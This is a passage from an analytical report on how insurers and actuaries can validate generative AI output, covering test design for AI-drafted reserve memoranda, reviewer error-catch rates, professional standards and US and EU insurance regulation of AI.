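This objection to the study's headline is right about a large class of work, and it is most convincing when an older program already supplies the right answers. Many life insurers still run models in APL, a decades-old programming language, and Prabhdeep Singh argued in the March bulletin that generative AI has made it realistic to translate them into Python. The validator can run both programs on every policy and investigate each difference. For example, Hatzesberger and Nonneman's ten translations of a simple reserving program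 all produced the same total.

Ordinary test cases also work on new code. In the same bulletin, Igor Nikitin and Jose Sanchez, co-founders of a company with its own actuarial modelling platform, described an experiment in adding a pension for the surviving spouse of someone who dies before retiring. Sanchez first did it his usual way, with AI completing lines of code as he typed, and took six hours. The next day he had the AI write as much of the code as possible, which took eight hours even though he had already solved the problem once. The AI got the structure roughly right, but its benefit calculation was only "almost right" and he had to correct it by hand.

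The experiment involved one person doing one task with early 2026 tools, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI can write actuarial code now, but it is better evidence about validation. The code had to run and pass a fixed set of test cases, a standard strict enough to reject versions that were almost right.

Test cases can't cover everything. A benefit program with ten yes-or-no options has 1,024 combinations. If an error appears only when three of the options have particular settings, 20 random test cases will miss it about 7% of the time. If it needs six particular settings, they will miss it about 73% of the time. Human programmers make such errors too, but they usually know which combinations worried them. Tests are also much less useful if the LLM writes them. An LLM that wrongly assumes mid-year payment might write a program that returns $196,116 and a test with the same wrong answer,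 so the program would pass.

Passing the tests is also not enough if nobody understands the code. A translation can reproduce a 20-year-old mistake and still pass, because it is tested against the old program. Staff also need to know which lines to change when a tax rule changes. Insurers with old APL models already have this problem, and accepting AI-generated code faster than staff can read it will make it worse.

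The objection also assumes that the insurer saves the program and uses it again. An agent like the one in Mark Spong's experience study writes code as it goes. If it does next year's study from scratch, it will write a new program that this year's validation won't cover. An insurer can avoid this by having the agent write the program once, validating it and letting the agent run only the saved version, but the agent then loses some of its ability to follow up on surprises in the data.

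The remaining failures involve no saved calculation. When an LLM explains a reserve, picks an assumption or finds a rating in an annual report, people use its answer directly. The headline is therefore too broad for generated code but about right for narrative, judgment and extraction. Among the SOA survey's AI users, more used it to interpret or write documents than to generate code, so narrative, judgment and extraction probably cover more of what actuaries currently do with AI than code generation does.

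### Tests that can replace replication

For these uses, the validator can start with reference cases, which are inputs with known answers. Hatzesberger and Nonneman's extraction test had 45 separate items to find, including 33 discount rates. They could also look at the passages the software had retrieved before the LLM answered, which showed whether an error came from the retrieval or from the LLM. Better search settings may fix the retrieval of wrong passages, but an LLM that misreads the right passages needs clearer instructions or a more capable model. Some reference cases should have no answer, to check that the LLM reports this instead of inventing one.

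Reference cases are especially useful for finding omissions. Mitch Stephenson, who works on model governance at Fannie Mae, asked Claude for the key actuarial sources on AI risk and governance. Claude listed 23 but left out an American Academy of Actuaries paper he expected. When he reworded the request, Claude included that paper but dropped a governance framework that had been in the first list. Stephenson noticed the omissions because he knew the field. A validator can also catch omissions by writing down what a complete answer must contain before running the test.

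The validator then needs a tolerance, which is how far an answer may be from the reference. Actuaries often accept small differences between two reserve models, but the same tolerance can be too loose for a memo. The end-of-year and mid-year reserves of $192,308 and $196,116 differ by 1.98%, so a 2% tolerance would let the wrong one through. When an LLM only has to copy a figure, the tolerance should be zero, apart from any rounding the insurer has specified.

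Text needs a different kind of comparison. Jeff Heaton's article in the March bulletin mentions three methods: measuring how much the meanings of two answers overlap, checking whether one implies or contradicts the other, and asking an LLM to score their similarity. Checking for contradictions is probably the most useful for a memo. "The reserve is adequate" and "the reserve is not adequate" share nearly all their words, so some similarity measures would rate them as close. An LLM can check for contradictions quickly, but if the same model wrote the draft, it may miss its own errors.

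Repeated runs measure how much the answers vary before anything changes, which matters most when a new version arrives. Heaton warned that if a vague prompt already produces quite different answers, it is hard to tell how much of any change comes from the new version. A validator can reduce this problem by running both versions on the same cases and examining those where the result changed. If eight cases went from pass to fail and one went the other way, the new version is probably worse. A split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

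Pinning the model's version lets the insurer choose when to make this comparison. The insurer also has to store each prompt with its attachments, retrieved passages, settings, model version and output. Running the same prompt again may still produce a different output, but the record lets a reviewer see exactly what the LLM received and produced. The record may contain medical or claims data, so it needs the same protection as the original files.

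### Testing an AI-drafted reserve memorandum

Suppose an insurer wants an LLM to draft its annual reserve memoranda. The insurer has six product lines and five years of signed memoranda for each, or 30 in all. The specification limits the LLM to describing the method, copying figures from the valuation system and explaining why the reserve changed. An actuary writes the conclusion on whether the reserve is adequate.

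The team uses 10 of the old memoranda to develop the prompt and sets the other 20 aside for testing. For each test case, the LLM gets the tables and the previous year's memorandum, but not the signed memorandum for the year being tested. A validator lists the facts that the draft must contain. The validator takes these facts from the valuation results because the signed memorandum may contain mistakes.

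The validator then creates 39 artificial cases by rerunning the valuation with different assumptions, and therefore knows in advance why the reserve changed in each one. When two assumptions change at once, the amount attributed to each depends on which is applied first, so the specification has to set the order or the graders have to accept both splits. Some cases are designed to cause mistakes. One is missing a table, and another includes last year's memorandum, which describes a death rate that the insurer has since replaced and that will reappear in the draft if no one checks it.

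Graders classify a wrong figure, a wrong reason for a change, an invented source or a missing limitation as a critical error, and clumsy wording as a minor one. Manathunga's article describes an industry framework, published in February 2026, that calls for formal go/no-go criteria before deployment. The insurer has to set the numerical threshold. If it wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of drafts contain a critical error, it can require 59 cases with no critical errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%, or run 93 cases and allow one failure. The table gives the chance that the tool passes.

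| True share of drafts with a critical error | 59 cases, no failures allowed | 93 cases, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 76% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

The shorter test rejects a fairly good tool almost half the time. The longer test rejects such a tool less often but needs 34 more cases. Both tests count only the first draft of each case. The team can generate two more drafts of each case to see whether mistakes recur, and should explain any critical error in those drafts before approving the tool.

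The team must not see the test cases while it writes the prompt. If it tried ten prompts that each had a 5% error rate, and the results were independent, at least one would pass the 59-case test about 39% of the time. The test also depends on how many critical errors the graders catch. If they caught only 44%, as one group of managers did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, finding no errors would support an upper limit of about 11% on the error rate instead of 5%. The validator can measure the graders' detection rate by planting errors in some of the drafts.

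Approval would cover one model version, one prompt and one set of input tables, and a change to any of them would require running the cases again. Waiting for mistakes in real memoranda would be too slow, because if the insurer produced six a year and each had a 5% chance of containing a critical error, it would see none in about 74% of years.

For six memoranda a year, though, this testing may take more time than it saves. Shane Leib called the extra work of proving that an AI's output is correct "verification debt". If preparing and grading each case takes two hours, 59 cases take 118 hours. If the tool saves four hours per memorandum, the insurer needs almost five years to recover that time, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. The testing is much easier to justify for a document that the insurer produces hundreds of times a year. For the memoranda, it would be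 more sensible to run a dozen difficult cases to learn where the tool goes wrong, and then have an actuary check every draft in full. The full check would be necessary because twelve clean results would still be consistent with critical errors in up to 22% of drafts.

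## Human review and the actuary's signature

The US profession's rules are fairly clear that an actuary who checks every draft in full and still misses a critical error is responsible for it. The rules can't settle whether one person can check AI's output well enough, and quickly enough, to justify other people's trust in the signature.

### Who answers for the work

US actuaries follow a Code of Professional Conduct, whose numbered rules are called precepts. Precept 1 requires integrity, competence, skill and care. Others require actuaries to be qualified for their work, follow the ASOPs and protect confidential information. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024) explains how these duties apply when an LLM does part of the work. Its main point is that an actuary can't use an AI result without validating it and then blame the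 model. The paper isn't binding, but this point follows from rules that are.

The paper also warns actuaries against using AI to fill a gap in their own knowledge. Using AI probably doesn't make someone qualified for a job they weren't already qualified to do. An actuary who has only worked on pensions could ask an LLM for a hurricane reserve and get a professional-looking draft, but wouldn't know which parts to doubt.

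The American Academy of Actuaries left minor uses, such as writing aids and internet search, out of the paper. That exclusion is sensible but hard to apply. In Hulme's article in *Professionalism in the Age of AI*, Michelle Iarkowski of the Actuarial Standards Board's casualty committee points out that "significant" and "material" have specific meanings in actuarial disclosures. An AI tool may treat them as ordinary words with many synonyms. An actuary who asks an LLM only to improve a paragraph's style could therefore end up signing a disclosure with a different meaning.

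ASOP 23, the standard on data quality, requires the actuary to consider whether data are appropriate, sufficient and reasonable, and to look for questionable values. It defines data as numerical, census or classification information, not general or qualitative information. Discount rates that an LLM extracts from an annual report would count as data, but its summary of why customers cancel their policies probably would not. If an insurer uses an LLM to produce new data for a recurring calculation, the American Academy of Actuaries advises validating each batch, because the output may have changed.

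ASOP 41, on communications, requires actuaries to be clear and to state how far their work relies on other sources, for example by saying whether anyone checked those sources for reasonableness. The Academy's paper suggests meeting this requirement by disclosing what the AI did, such as searching, summarising documents, producing model inputs or evaluating results. A regulator would have a better idea of what to ask after reading "An LLM drafted section 3, and an actuary compared every figure in it with the valuation" than after reading "We used AI".

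Actuaries routinely rely on information from other people. For example, a health actuary who certifies an insurer's rates may get some of the information from an underwriter. According to guidance from the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, which advises actuaries on their professional obligations, the actuary must still check that the information is reasonable under ASOP 41. But the actuary doesn't normally have to audit it in full.

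Checking only whether the work looks reasonable is less adequate for an LLM's draft than for an underwriter's figures, because the underwriter can explain the figures, while an LLM's explanation may be as unreliable as its draft. Joyce Hwu, who was helping to revise a standard on insurance pricing, asked in Hulme's article whether AI is now another "party", with consequences for disclosure and for control of the actuary's work.

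The Academy's paper treats generative AI as a model, not a colleague, so the relevant rules are those for models built by others, mainly in ASOP 56. The actuary must make a reasonable attempt to understand the model and must disclose the extent of their reliance on it. Actuaries are also responsible for work done under their supervision, but the paper leaves them to judge whether that includes work by AI tools they customise. Their answer makes little difference to the final signature because, as Shane Leib wrote in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, the actuary remains responsible whether the work came from a colleague, a vendor's software or AI.

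### What the standards board is drafting

The Actuarial Standards Board does not appear to be drafting a standard on AI. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 14 new or revised standards at various stages, none of them about AI. The drafts open for comment in August 2026 were on health risk adjustment, Medicaid rates and reinsurance pricing, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Update* (2026). The Board could have approved an AI project since then.

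The Actuarial Standards Board's chairperson, Laura Hanson, told Hulme that the existing standards still require the same level of professionalism. Darrell Knapp, a former chair, thought that four of them, on risk classification, data, communications and modelling, made "a pretty good set" for AI. There is also a practical argument for relying on existing standards. The Board approved its second draft of a revised ASOP 41 in October 2024 and its third in December 2025, according to its *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* page, so a standard written around the AI tools of October 2024 would have been out of date before the next draft.

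The revision of ASOP 41 may still change what actuaries must disclose about AI. The Actuarial Standards Board's *ASOP No. 41 Second Exposure Draft* (2024) expanded the guidance on reliance on others. After receiving 28 comment letters, the Board expanded the discussion of disclosures in the third draft and took comments on that draft until 1 June 2026.

Kent (2026), who commented for the Academy's casualty council, didn't mention AI, but her proposal about which actuaries to identify is relevant to it. The third draft says that a communication should identify all the actuaries responsible for it. For clarity, Kent wanted the communication to identify those responsible for the underlying actuarial services. When one actuary does the analysis and writes the memo, both wordings refer to the same person. They could refer to different people if one actuary does the analysis and another has an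 LLM write it up.

Kent also asked whether a phone call or online meeting becomes an actuarial report if someone records or transcribes it. Many companies now use AI to transcribe meetings. If the answer is yes, an actuary's casual explanation of a reserve could need the same disclosures as a formal report.

### More drafts, same reviewers

Philip Natoli, the chief actuary of the small-business insurer ERGO NEXT, told Davis (2026), in *Actuaries face an AI reckoning*, that building reserve models in Excel was a full-time job early in his career. He recently gave an AI agent a set of data and got a reserve study in seconds. He rated its quality highly, but said the actuary still has to be accountable for every analysis, which he expected to create a new bottleneck.

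Suppose 5% of an AI tool's outputs contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. Of 100 outputs, five contain a serious error, and reviewers catch four and miss one. Of 500 outputs, 25 contain a serious error and reviewers miss five. The table adds two other ways of reviewing 500 outputs, based on the assumptions that a careful review takes 30 minutes and that a six-minute review catches only 40% of errors.

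| Outputs | Review of each output | Total review time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One reviewer, 30 minutes | 50 hours | 80% | 1 |
| 500 | One reviewer, 30 minutes | 250 hours | 80% | 5 |
| 500 | One reviewer, 6 minutes | 50 hours | 40% | 15 |
| 500 | Two independent reviewers, 30 minutes each | 500 hours | 96% | 1 |

In both of the first two rows, 1% of outputs have an undetected error. If the insurer always needed 500 analyses, and its staff made mistakes at the same rate before AI, then AI has done no harm. The five errors are a problem if the insurer produces the extra 400 analyses only because they now take little work, and managers then rely on them.

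In the third row, the insurer gets five times the output with no extra review time, which is probably the most tempting choice, but there are 15 times as many errors as in the first row. In the last row, the number of errors falls back to one, but review takes ten times as long, and this result depends on the second reviewer catching 80% of what the first one missed. Two actuaries with the same training are likely to miss the same things. If the second caught only 40% of the remaining errors, three would get through.

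In his article *A human in the loop*, Tom Durkin, who runs insurance consulting at the UK firm LCP, suggests reducing the number of things people have to review. He recommends using AI to build reusable components, testing those thoroughly, and then checking only how staff apply or change them. If the 500 outputs came from 20 components, reviewers could spend ten hours on each component and still use less time than in the second row, though they would need some of the time saved to check how staff used the components. However, an error in one component would affect 25 outputs on average.

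He also suggests having AI flag individual judgments, such as an unusual pattern in how claims develop, and show the effect of alternative assumptions, so the actuary can concentrate on the parts that need expertise. But the actuary would then see mostly what the AI flagged, which is why Durkin insists that reviewers be free to reject all the options. Reviewers also need the authority to disagree and the time to do so, which an actuary with 40 drafts to sign by Friday may not have.

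### How many errors people catch

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and experiments suggest it may be too high. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, one group of managers caught only about 44% of the errors. At that rate, reviewers would miss about three errors in 100 outputs and 14 in 500. The documents concerned finance and human resources, so an actuary reviewing a reserve might do better.

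*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical trial that tested whether professionals trained in AI still follow its mistakes. The researchers gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the doctors could consult sound recommendations from an LLM, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could also use their ordinary reference sources.

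The doctors with sound recommendations scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy, and the others scored about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, they must have lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

This trial was small, and it used a tool that was wrong half the time, far worse than any an insurer would approve. Such frequent errors might have made the doctors more suspicious than usual, so rarer errors might be harder to catch. But the researchers designed the errors, and real ones may be easier to notice. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not stop bad recommendations from lowering the doctors' accuracy. It doesn't show that AI made them worse overall, because the comparison was with good AI advice, not with doctors working alone.

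Neither experiment tested actuaries, and nobody appears to have published one that did. An insurer can run its own by checking whether reviewers spot known errors in test cases. Durkin recommends this check, partly because people may question AI less after a long run of plausible results. A few test cases won't be enough to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, compared with about 66% to 90% if they catch 40 of 50.

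The insurer should also report separately what share of each kind of error reviewers caught, because wrong reasons are harder to spot than wrong totals. An average of 80% could mean that they caught 100% of the wrong totals but only 60% of the wrong reasons. Reviewers will probably read more carefully than usual if they know a batch is a test, so the insurer has to mix the planted errors in with ordinary work. Someone then has to make sure the errors are removed before anyone uses that work.

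### Where the saved time goes

Leib argued in the same May bulletin that the time AI saves in drafting is often spent later on extra work. Besides verification debt, the work of checking the output, he described defensibility debt, the work of explaining why the output is correct to someone entitled to ask, such as an auditor. Actuaries who write a memorandum themselves already know why it takes one approach and not another, but if they only review it, they may have to work that out when an auditor asks.

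Suppose a memorandum takes four hours to write, one to check and one to defend. With AI, the draft takes half an hour, but checking takes three hours and defending it takes two. The total falls from six hours to five and a half, although the actuary remembers saving three and a half hours on the draft. If checking took four hours, the total would rise to six and a half. With three hours of checking, even an instant draft would save only one hour out of the original six, so the insurer would gain more from drafts that were easier to check than from faster drafts.

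Leib's main evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks from those projects, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

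The programmers in METR's trial wrongly believed that AI saved them time, and that result may be the more useful one for insurers. About 80% of experienced AI users in the SOA's member survey also said it saved time. They may well be right, since many use AI for easier tasks such as summarising documents, but their answers are weak evidence either way.

The result about speed comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025, and Leib, writing in May 2026, did not mention what METR had found since. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

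METR didn't trust these figures. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks for the same reason. This probably excluded many of the people and tasks that benefited most, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger. The tools have also improved a great deal since then. The 19% slowdown is therefore not a good estimate of how AI affects programmers now, let alone actuaries.

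Leib's comparison between programming and actuarial work still has some merit. Both programmers and actuaries maintain large systems full of rules that nobody wrote down. An LLM will leave out a special arrangement for policies sold in 1998 if nobody has given it that information. Leib thought this problem was worse for actuaries, because so much of their knowledge about products, tax rules and old controls is only in people's memories.

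Actuarial errors also tend to surface later than programming errors. A mistake in a program often causes a crash or a failed test while the programmer is still working on it, but a wrong reserve can look normal until an audit, when several other reports may already have used the figure. A trial that stops timing when someone finishes the task would leave out the time spent correcting such errors, so it could overstate how much AI helps actuaries.

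Other differences favour AI. METR deliberately studied experts on systems they knew well, who have the least to gain from help. Actuaries also have to read unfamiliar regulations, clean data from companies their employer has just bought, and write the same kind of report every quarter. An insurer could test whether AI helps by copying METR's first design. It would randomly allow or forbid AI for each of a few hundred ordinary tasks, and count the hours until the reviewer signs off, plus any hours spent on corrections over the following year. It would have to start before its actuaries also refuse to work without AI.

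### How junior actuaries learn to review

Experienced actuaries can often tell that a reserve is wrong before they know why. Many learned this by building reserves themselves and getting them wrong. Aree Bly, a former consulting actuary who now coaches professionals, described the process in the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. As an analyst, she would run a model that had worked on an earlier product, and it would crash or give nonsense. After a few hours, she would go back and ask what problem the model was meant to solve. She thinks AI is taking away this kind of work, which is how actuaries develop their judgment.

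Juniors often do the tasks that actuaries expect AI to change most. In the same bulletin, Dave Ingram asked past contributors which areas of traditional work AI would augment or automate the most. All of them chose data collection and cleaning, 77% chose preparing regulatory reports and 46% chose routine reserving. The percentages are consistent with only 13 respondents, all of whom had already written about AI, so they are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

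Optimists reply that the profession has been through this before. According to an essay in The Actuary, actuaries once calculated premiums and reserves by hand, with logarithm tables. When mainframe computers took over the arithmetic, actuaries moved on to work that had been impractical, such as running stochastic models at scale. On this view, AI will take over more of the calculation and leave actuaries more time for judgment. Several of Ingram's contributors said much the same.

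History supports part of this, since few people would argue that actuaries need logarithm tables to understand mortality. But the mainframe only did the arithmetic, and the junior actuary still chose the method, built the model and worked out why the answer looked odd. *Insurance Actuaries in the Age of Agentic AI*, an open letter that urges the Casualty Actuarial Society to change its exams, makes this distinction. Spreadsheets automated arithmetic, while AI agents can also choose the data and the method, evaluate the result and try again, which are the steps Bly learned from.

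The essay in The Actuary also says that knowing when to distrust a model takes years of working with models. If so, the hopeful future it describes depends on junior actuaries still getting that experience.

An experiment on programmers offers some evidence for the pessimists. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with access to an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

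A reviewer has to find errors. But the experiment covered one short task and tested people immediately afterwards, while an actuary trains for years and may catch up. People who asked the AI to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code, so a company might avoid much of the loss in learning by changing how its trainees use AI.

Dave Dillon proposed ways to do this in the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. Juniors would practise basic skills without AI early on, present their results live and answer questions. Employers would train reviewers and give the role more status. Bly would check whether juniors can defend AI-assisted work, extend it without going back to the AI, and apply it to a different problem. These tests are reasonable, and managers could start using them right away.

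The cost of training may discourage employers. If a trainee spends three days building a reserve that an agent could build in a minute, the insurer pays for three days and gets nothing it can use. The trainee may later take the skill to a competitor. Professional bodies have less of this problem because they can require everyone to train. The open letter calls on the Casualty Actuarial Society to shift its exams from calculation to judgment and assess candidates on realistic cases with incomplete information. This would show whether candidates can reason about a problem, though a few exams are unlikely to replace years of practice.

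A long trial could show which of the two views is right. A group of insurers could randomly assign new trainees either to use AI from the start or to build models without it for their first year. Two years later, both groups would review the same reserve reports with planted errors, once with AI and once without. They would also set an assumption for a product they had never seen. If the share of errors caught had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across trainees, about 36 trainees in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between the groups.

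The optimists would expect the group that used AI from the start to find about as many errors as the other group and do better on the unfamiliar product. Bly's concern would be justified if the group that started with AI found fewer errors even when it could use AI. If it found fewer only when working without AI, that would matter less because actuaries will normally have AI, although they would then depend on the tool to help check its own work.

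Waiting for real mistakes would take much longer than two years. The first level of exams alone can take up to seven years, so many people who started in 2026 won't sign a reserve opinion until the 2030s. Until then, experienced actuaries who learned without AI will catch some of the juniors' errors, which could hide a decline in the juniors' judgment until those reviewers retire.

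## What insurance regulators require of AI

Insurance regulators supervise companies, and most of what they have written about AI concerns decisions about customers. An insurer that uses an LLM to help set someone's premium can expect questions from regulators in many US states, and will face strict duties in the European Union once the relevant part of the EU's AI Act applies. If an actuary uses the same LLM to draft a reserve memorandum, the older rules on reserves and financial reporting are still the main ones that apply, though examiners have begun to ask about AI in that work too.

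| Text | Who it applies to | Legal force | Does it reach an LLM used for reserves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers in states that adopted it | Guidance on existing law | Barely |
| NAIC examination supplement | Insurers that a state decides to question | Draft as of August 2026, optional for states | Yes, if the financial effect is material |
| Colorado's governance regulation | Life, car and health insurers using outside consumer data | Binding | No |
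| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | US financial firms that choose to use it | Voluntary | Yes |
| Opinion of EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority | National supervisors, and insurers through them | Guidance on existing law | Yes |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of AI for life and health insurance pricing | Binding once they apply | No |

### The NAIC's model bulletin

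States are the main regulators of US insurers, so the NAIC writes model texts that each state can choose to adopt. The NAIC (2023) approved its model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin's force comes from older laws on unfair trade practices, claims and rates, which apply to a decision whether or not AI contributed to it. The bulletin itself is neither a model law nor a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* pointed out. At least 24 states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI by Insurers*, and others have issued their own rules or guidance. Connecticut's version, the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC 25*, also requires insurers based in the state to complete an AI certification.

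The bulletin mainly calls for insurers to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it. The programme should cover each system from design to retirement, including systems bought from vendors, and include a way to tell customers that the insurer is using AI. Controls should be stricter where a mistake could harm customers more.

In an investigation, the state may ask for the programme itself, an inventory of AI systems, the sources of their data, validation results and vendor contracts. An insurer can show compliance in other ways, because the bulletin doesn't prescribe particular practices or documents.

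An LLM counts as AI under the bulletin's definitions, which include systems that generate text. But the programme only has to cover systems that make or support decisions related to regulated insurance practices. The bulletin's examples of these practices range from product design and pricing to claims and fraud detection, but don't include reserving. The programme probably has to cover an LLM that writes code for a pricing model, but probably not one that drafts a reserve memorandum. This is because a reserve isn't a decision about any individual policyholder, even though an inadequate one may harm policyholders.

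The bulletin is also vague about repeatability and reproducibility, the properties generative AI most often lacks. It lists them among the things to assess, but only for predictive models, which it defines as methods that find patterns in historical data and predict outcomes. Summarizing a document doesn't obviously fit that definition. For AI systems in general, the NAIC expects validation and retesting, and suggests comparison with expert review as one method. It says validation should suit the type of system, "whether based on Predictive Models or Generative AI", but sets no error rate or number of test cases.

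### A questionnaire for examiners

The NAIC has since drafted a questionnaire to help examiners find out what insurers do in practice. The August 2026 draft, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, 2026), has four parts. In the first, the insurer counts its AI systems and models by area of the business. Depending on the answers, the examiner can then ask about the written programme, individual high-risk models and the data they use.

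This draft covers actuarial work more directly than the bulletin does. The first part has a row for reserves and valuations, and a separate question on the number of generative or agentic models with a material financial impact. The second part has questions about AI that affects material information in the financial statements, and about how the insurer oversees material AI systems used by outside professionals, including actuaries. The oversight question therefore still applies when an insurer sends its reserving to a consultancy.

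A small difference in code can be material. The two LLM-written reserve programs described earlier differed by about 2% because of a timing assumption, which would be about $9.9 million on $500 million of reserves. If the insurer's materiality threshold were $5 million, the examiner would presumably want to know that an LLM had written the program. The draft defines an AI model as something that learns from data, so the insurer could reply that the finished program isn't one, but it would have a harder time avoiding the question about financial statements.

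Examiners also want insurers to rate each use of AI by its inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. An insurer therefore can't rate an LLM as low-risk on the grounds that an actuary reviews everything it writes.

Twelve states began testing the questionnaire in March 2026. Most chose between one and ten insurers and two chose more than ten, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), so the test covered at least 32 insurers if every state went ahead. Some states used the questionnaire in formal examinations and others used it as a survey.

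The early lessons were mostly about the questions, where companies and regulators needed clearer definitions, especially of materiality. The summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* also lists an explicit request for a model inventory, which earlier drafts had only implied. Regulators found that AI use varied widely between companies and types of insurance. The NAIC's updates up to August don't report how many insurers had a working programme or had tested their generative AI. Individual answers are confidential, but the NAIC could publish totals, which would be better evidence of a governance gap than most of the surveys of insurers.

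The working group planned two more drafts before a vote at the NAIC's autumn meeting. Even the final version would be optional for states, and according to the August draft, its questions about the written programme are not meant to create new requirements for that programme. But an insurer that expects an examiner to ask for an inventory has a good reason to keep one.

A company may still struggle to provide the evidence. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, the rating agency, told the working group in August that when he asks about governance, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and hadn't seen much documentation. He would rather see an example of a person who challenged an AI result and changed it or stopped the process. An insurer could collect such examples with little effort by recording what reviewers correct, provided that it starts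 before an examination.

### Vendors and new state proposals

An insurer that uses a vendor's LLM needs the vendor's help to answer some of these questions. The NAIC's bulletin suggests contract terms, where available, that give the insurer the right to audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Imsirovic noted that insurers can struggle to get testing rights and notice of important updates.

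A separate NAIC group has therefore looked at regulating the vendors. In December 2025 it released for comment a risk-based framework for vendors of outside data and models, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025). The NAIC has since referred to a "Third Party Registration Framework", so vendors would presumably have to register with regulators. Registration is easier to imagine for a company that sells risk scores to insurers than for one that sells a general-purpose LLM to every industry, because the LLM's vendor may not know that an insurer is using it for pricing.

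California has asked insurers how they use and govern AI, and will use the answers, due on 30 December 2026, to decide whether it needs more safeguards or guidance, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The state has also finalised a rule requiring insurers to assess how AI, climate change and other risks could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). An insurer that relied heavily on AI for its reserves might reasonably include that reliance in the assessment.

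### Colorado's regulation and the Treasury's framework

Colorado has gone further than the bulletin. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or through algorithms that use it. In September 2023 the state adopted a regulation requiring life insurers that use such data to create a governance and risk management framework, according to BakerHostetler's *NAIC Adopts Model Bulletin on Artificial Intelligence*. Colorado extended the regulation to car and health insurers in 2025. Insurers must document the data and models they use, test for unfair discrimination and report their compliance to the state.

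Whether the regulation applies depends on where the data came from and what the insurer does with it, and much less on the type of model. It covers a simple formula based on credit scores, but not an LLM that drafts a reserve memorandum from the insurer's own valuation tables.

Rules written specifically for AI may also be more vulnerable to federal intervention. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. The recommendation is not binding, but if Congress followed it, the NAIC's bulletin would probably be less likely to be overridden than Colorado's regulation, because the bulletin applies insurance laws that cover decisions made with or without AI.

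The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released in February 2026, is voluntary and covers banks as well as insurers. It adapts NIST's general AI framework, whose four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For the memorandum tool described earlier, governing would mean naming the person responsible for it. Mapping would mean recording what the tool does, which tables it receives and who relies on the draft. The 59 test cases would be part of measuring, and managing would include deciding whether to fix, restrict or withdraw the tool after a failure.

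Those functions apply whether or not a customer is affected, so an actuarial department could use them for drafting, coding and summarising. It wouldn't have to produce evidence for anyone, though a completed set of records might impress an examiner. The NAIC's bulletin expressly allows insurers to base their programmes on a framework from an official standards body and names NIST's as an example.

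### The European rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include car insurance, home insurance or reserving. The supplier of a high-risk system must test its accuracy, prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. The insurer that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

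These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing.

An insurer can also become the supplier if it changes a tool's intended purpose to a high-risk one, for example by setting up a general-purpose chat assistant to price life insurance. The supplier's duties may then pass to the insurer, including documentation it expected the vendor to provide.

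EIOPA's opinion of August 2025 covers most of the remaining uses of AI in insurance. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and based it on existing insurance law, including Solvency II, the EU's rules on insurers' capital and governance. EIOPA expects insurers to assess the risk of each AI use and apply proportionate controls in areas such as data quality, records, explainability, human oversight and accuracy. Because Solvency II also governs how insurers calculate and oversee their reserves, the opinion is not naturally limited to decisions about customers. It therefore covers an EU actuary who uses an LLM for reserve code more clearly than the NAIC's bulletin covers a US actuary who does the same, though a low-risk use may need only light controls.

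### Summarising medical records for pricing

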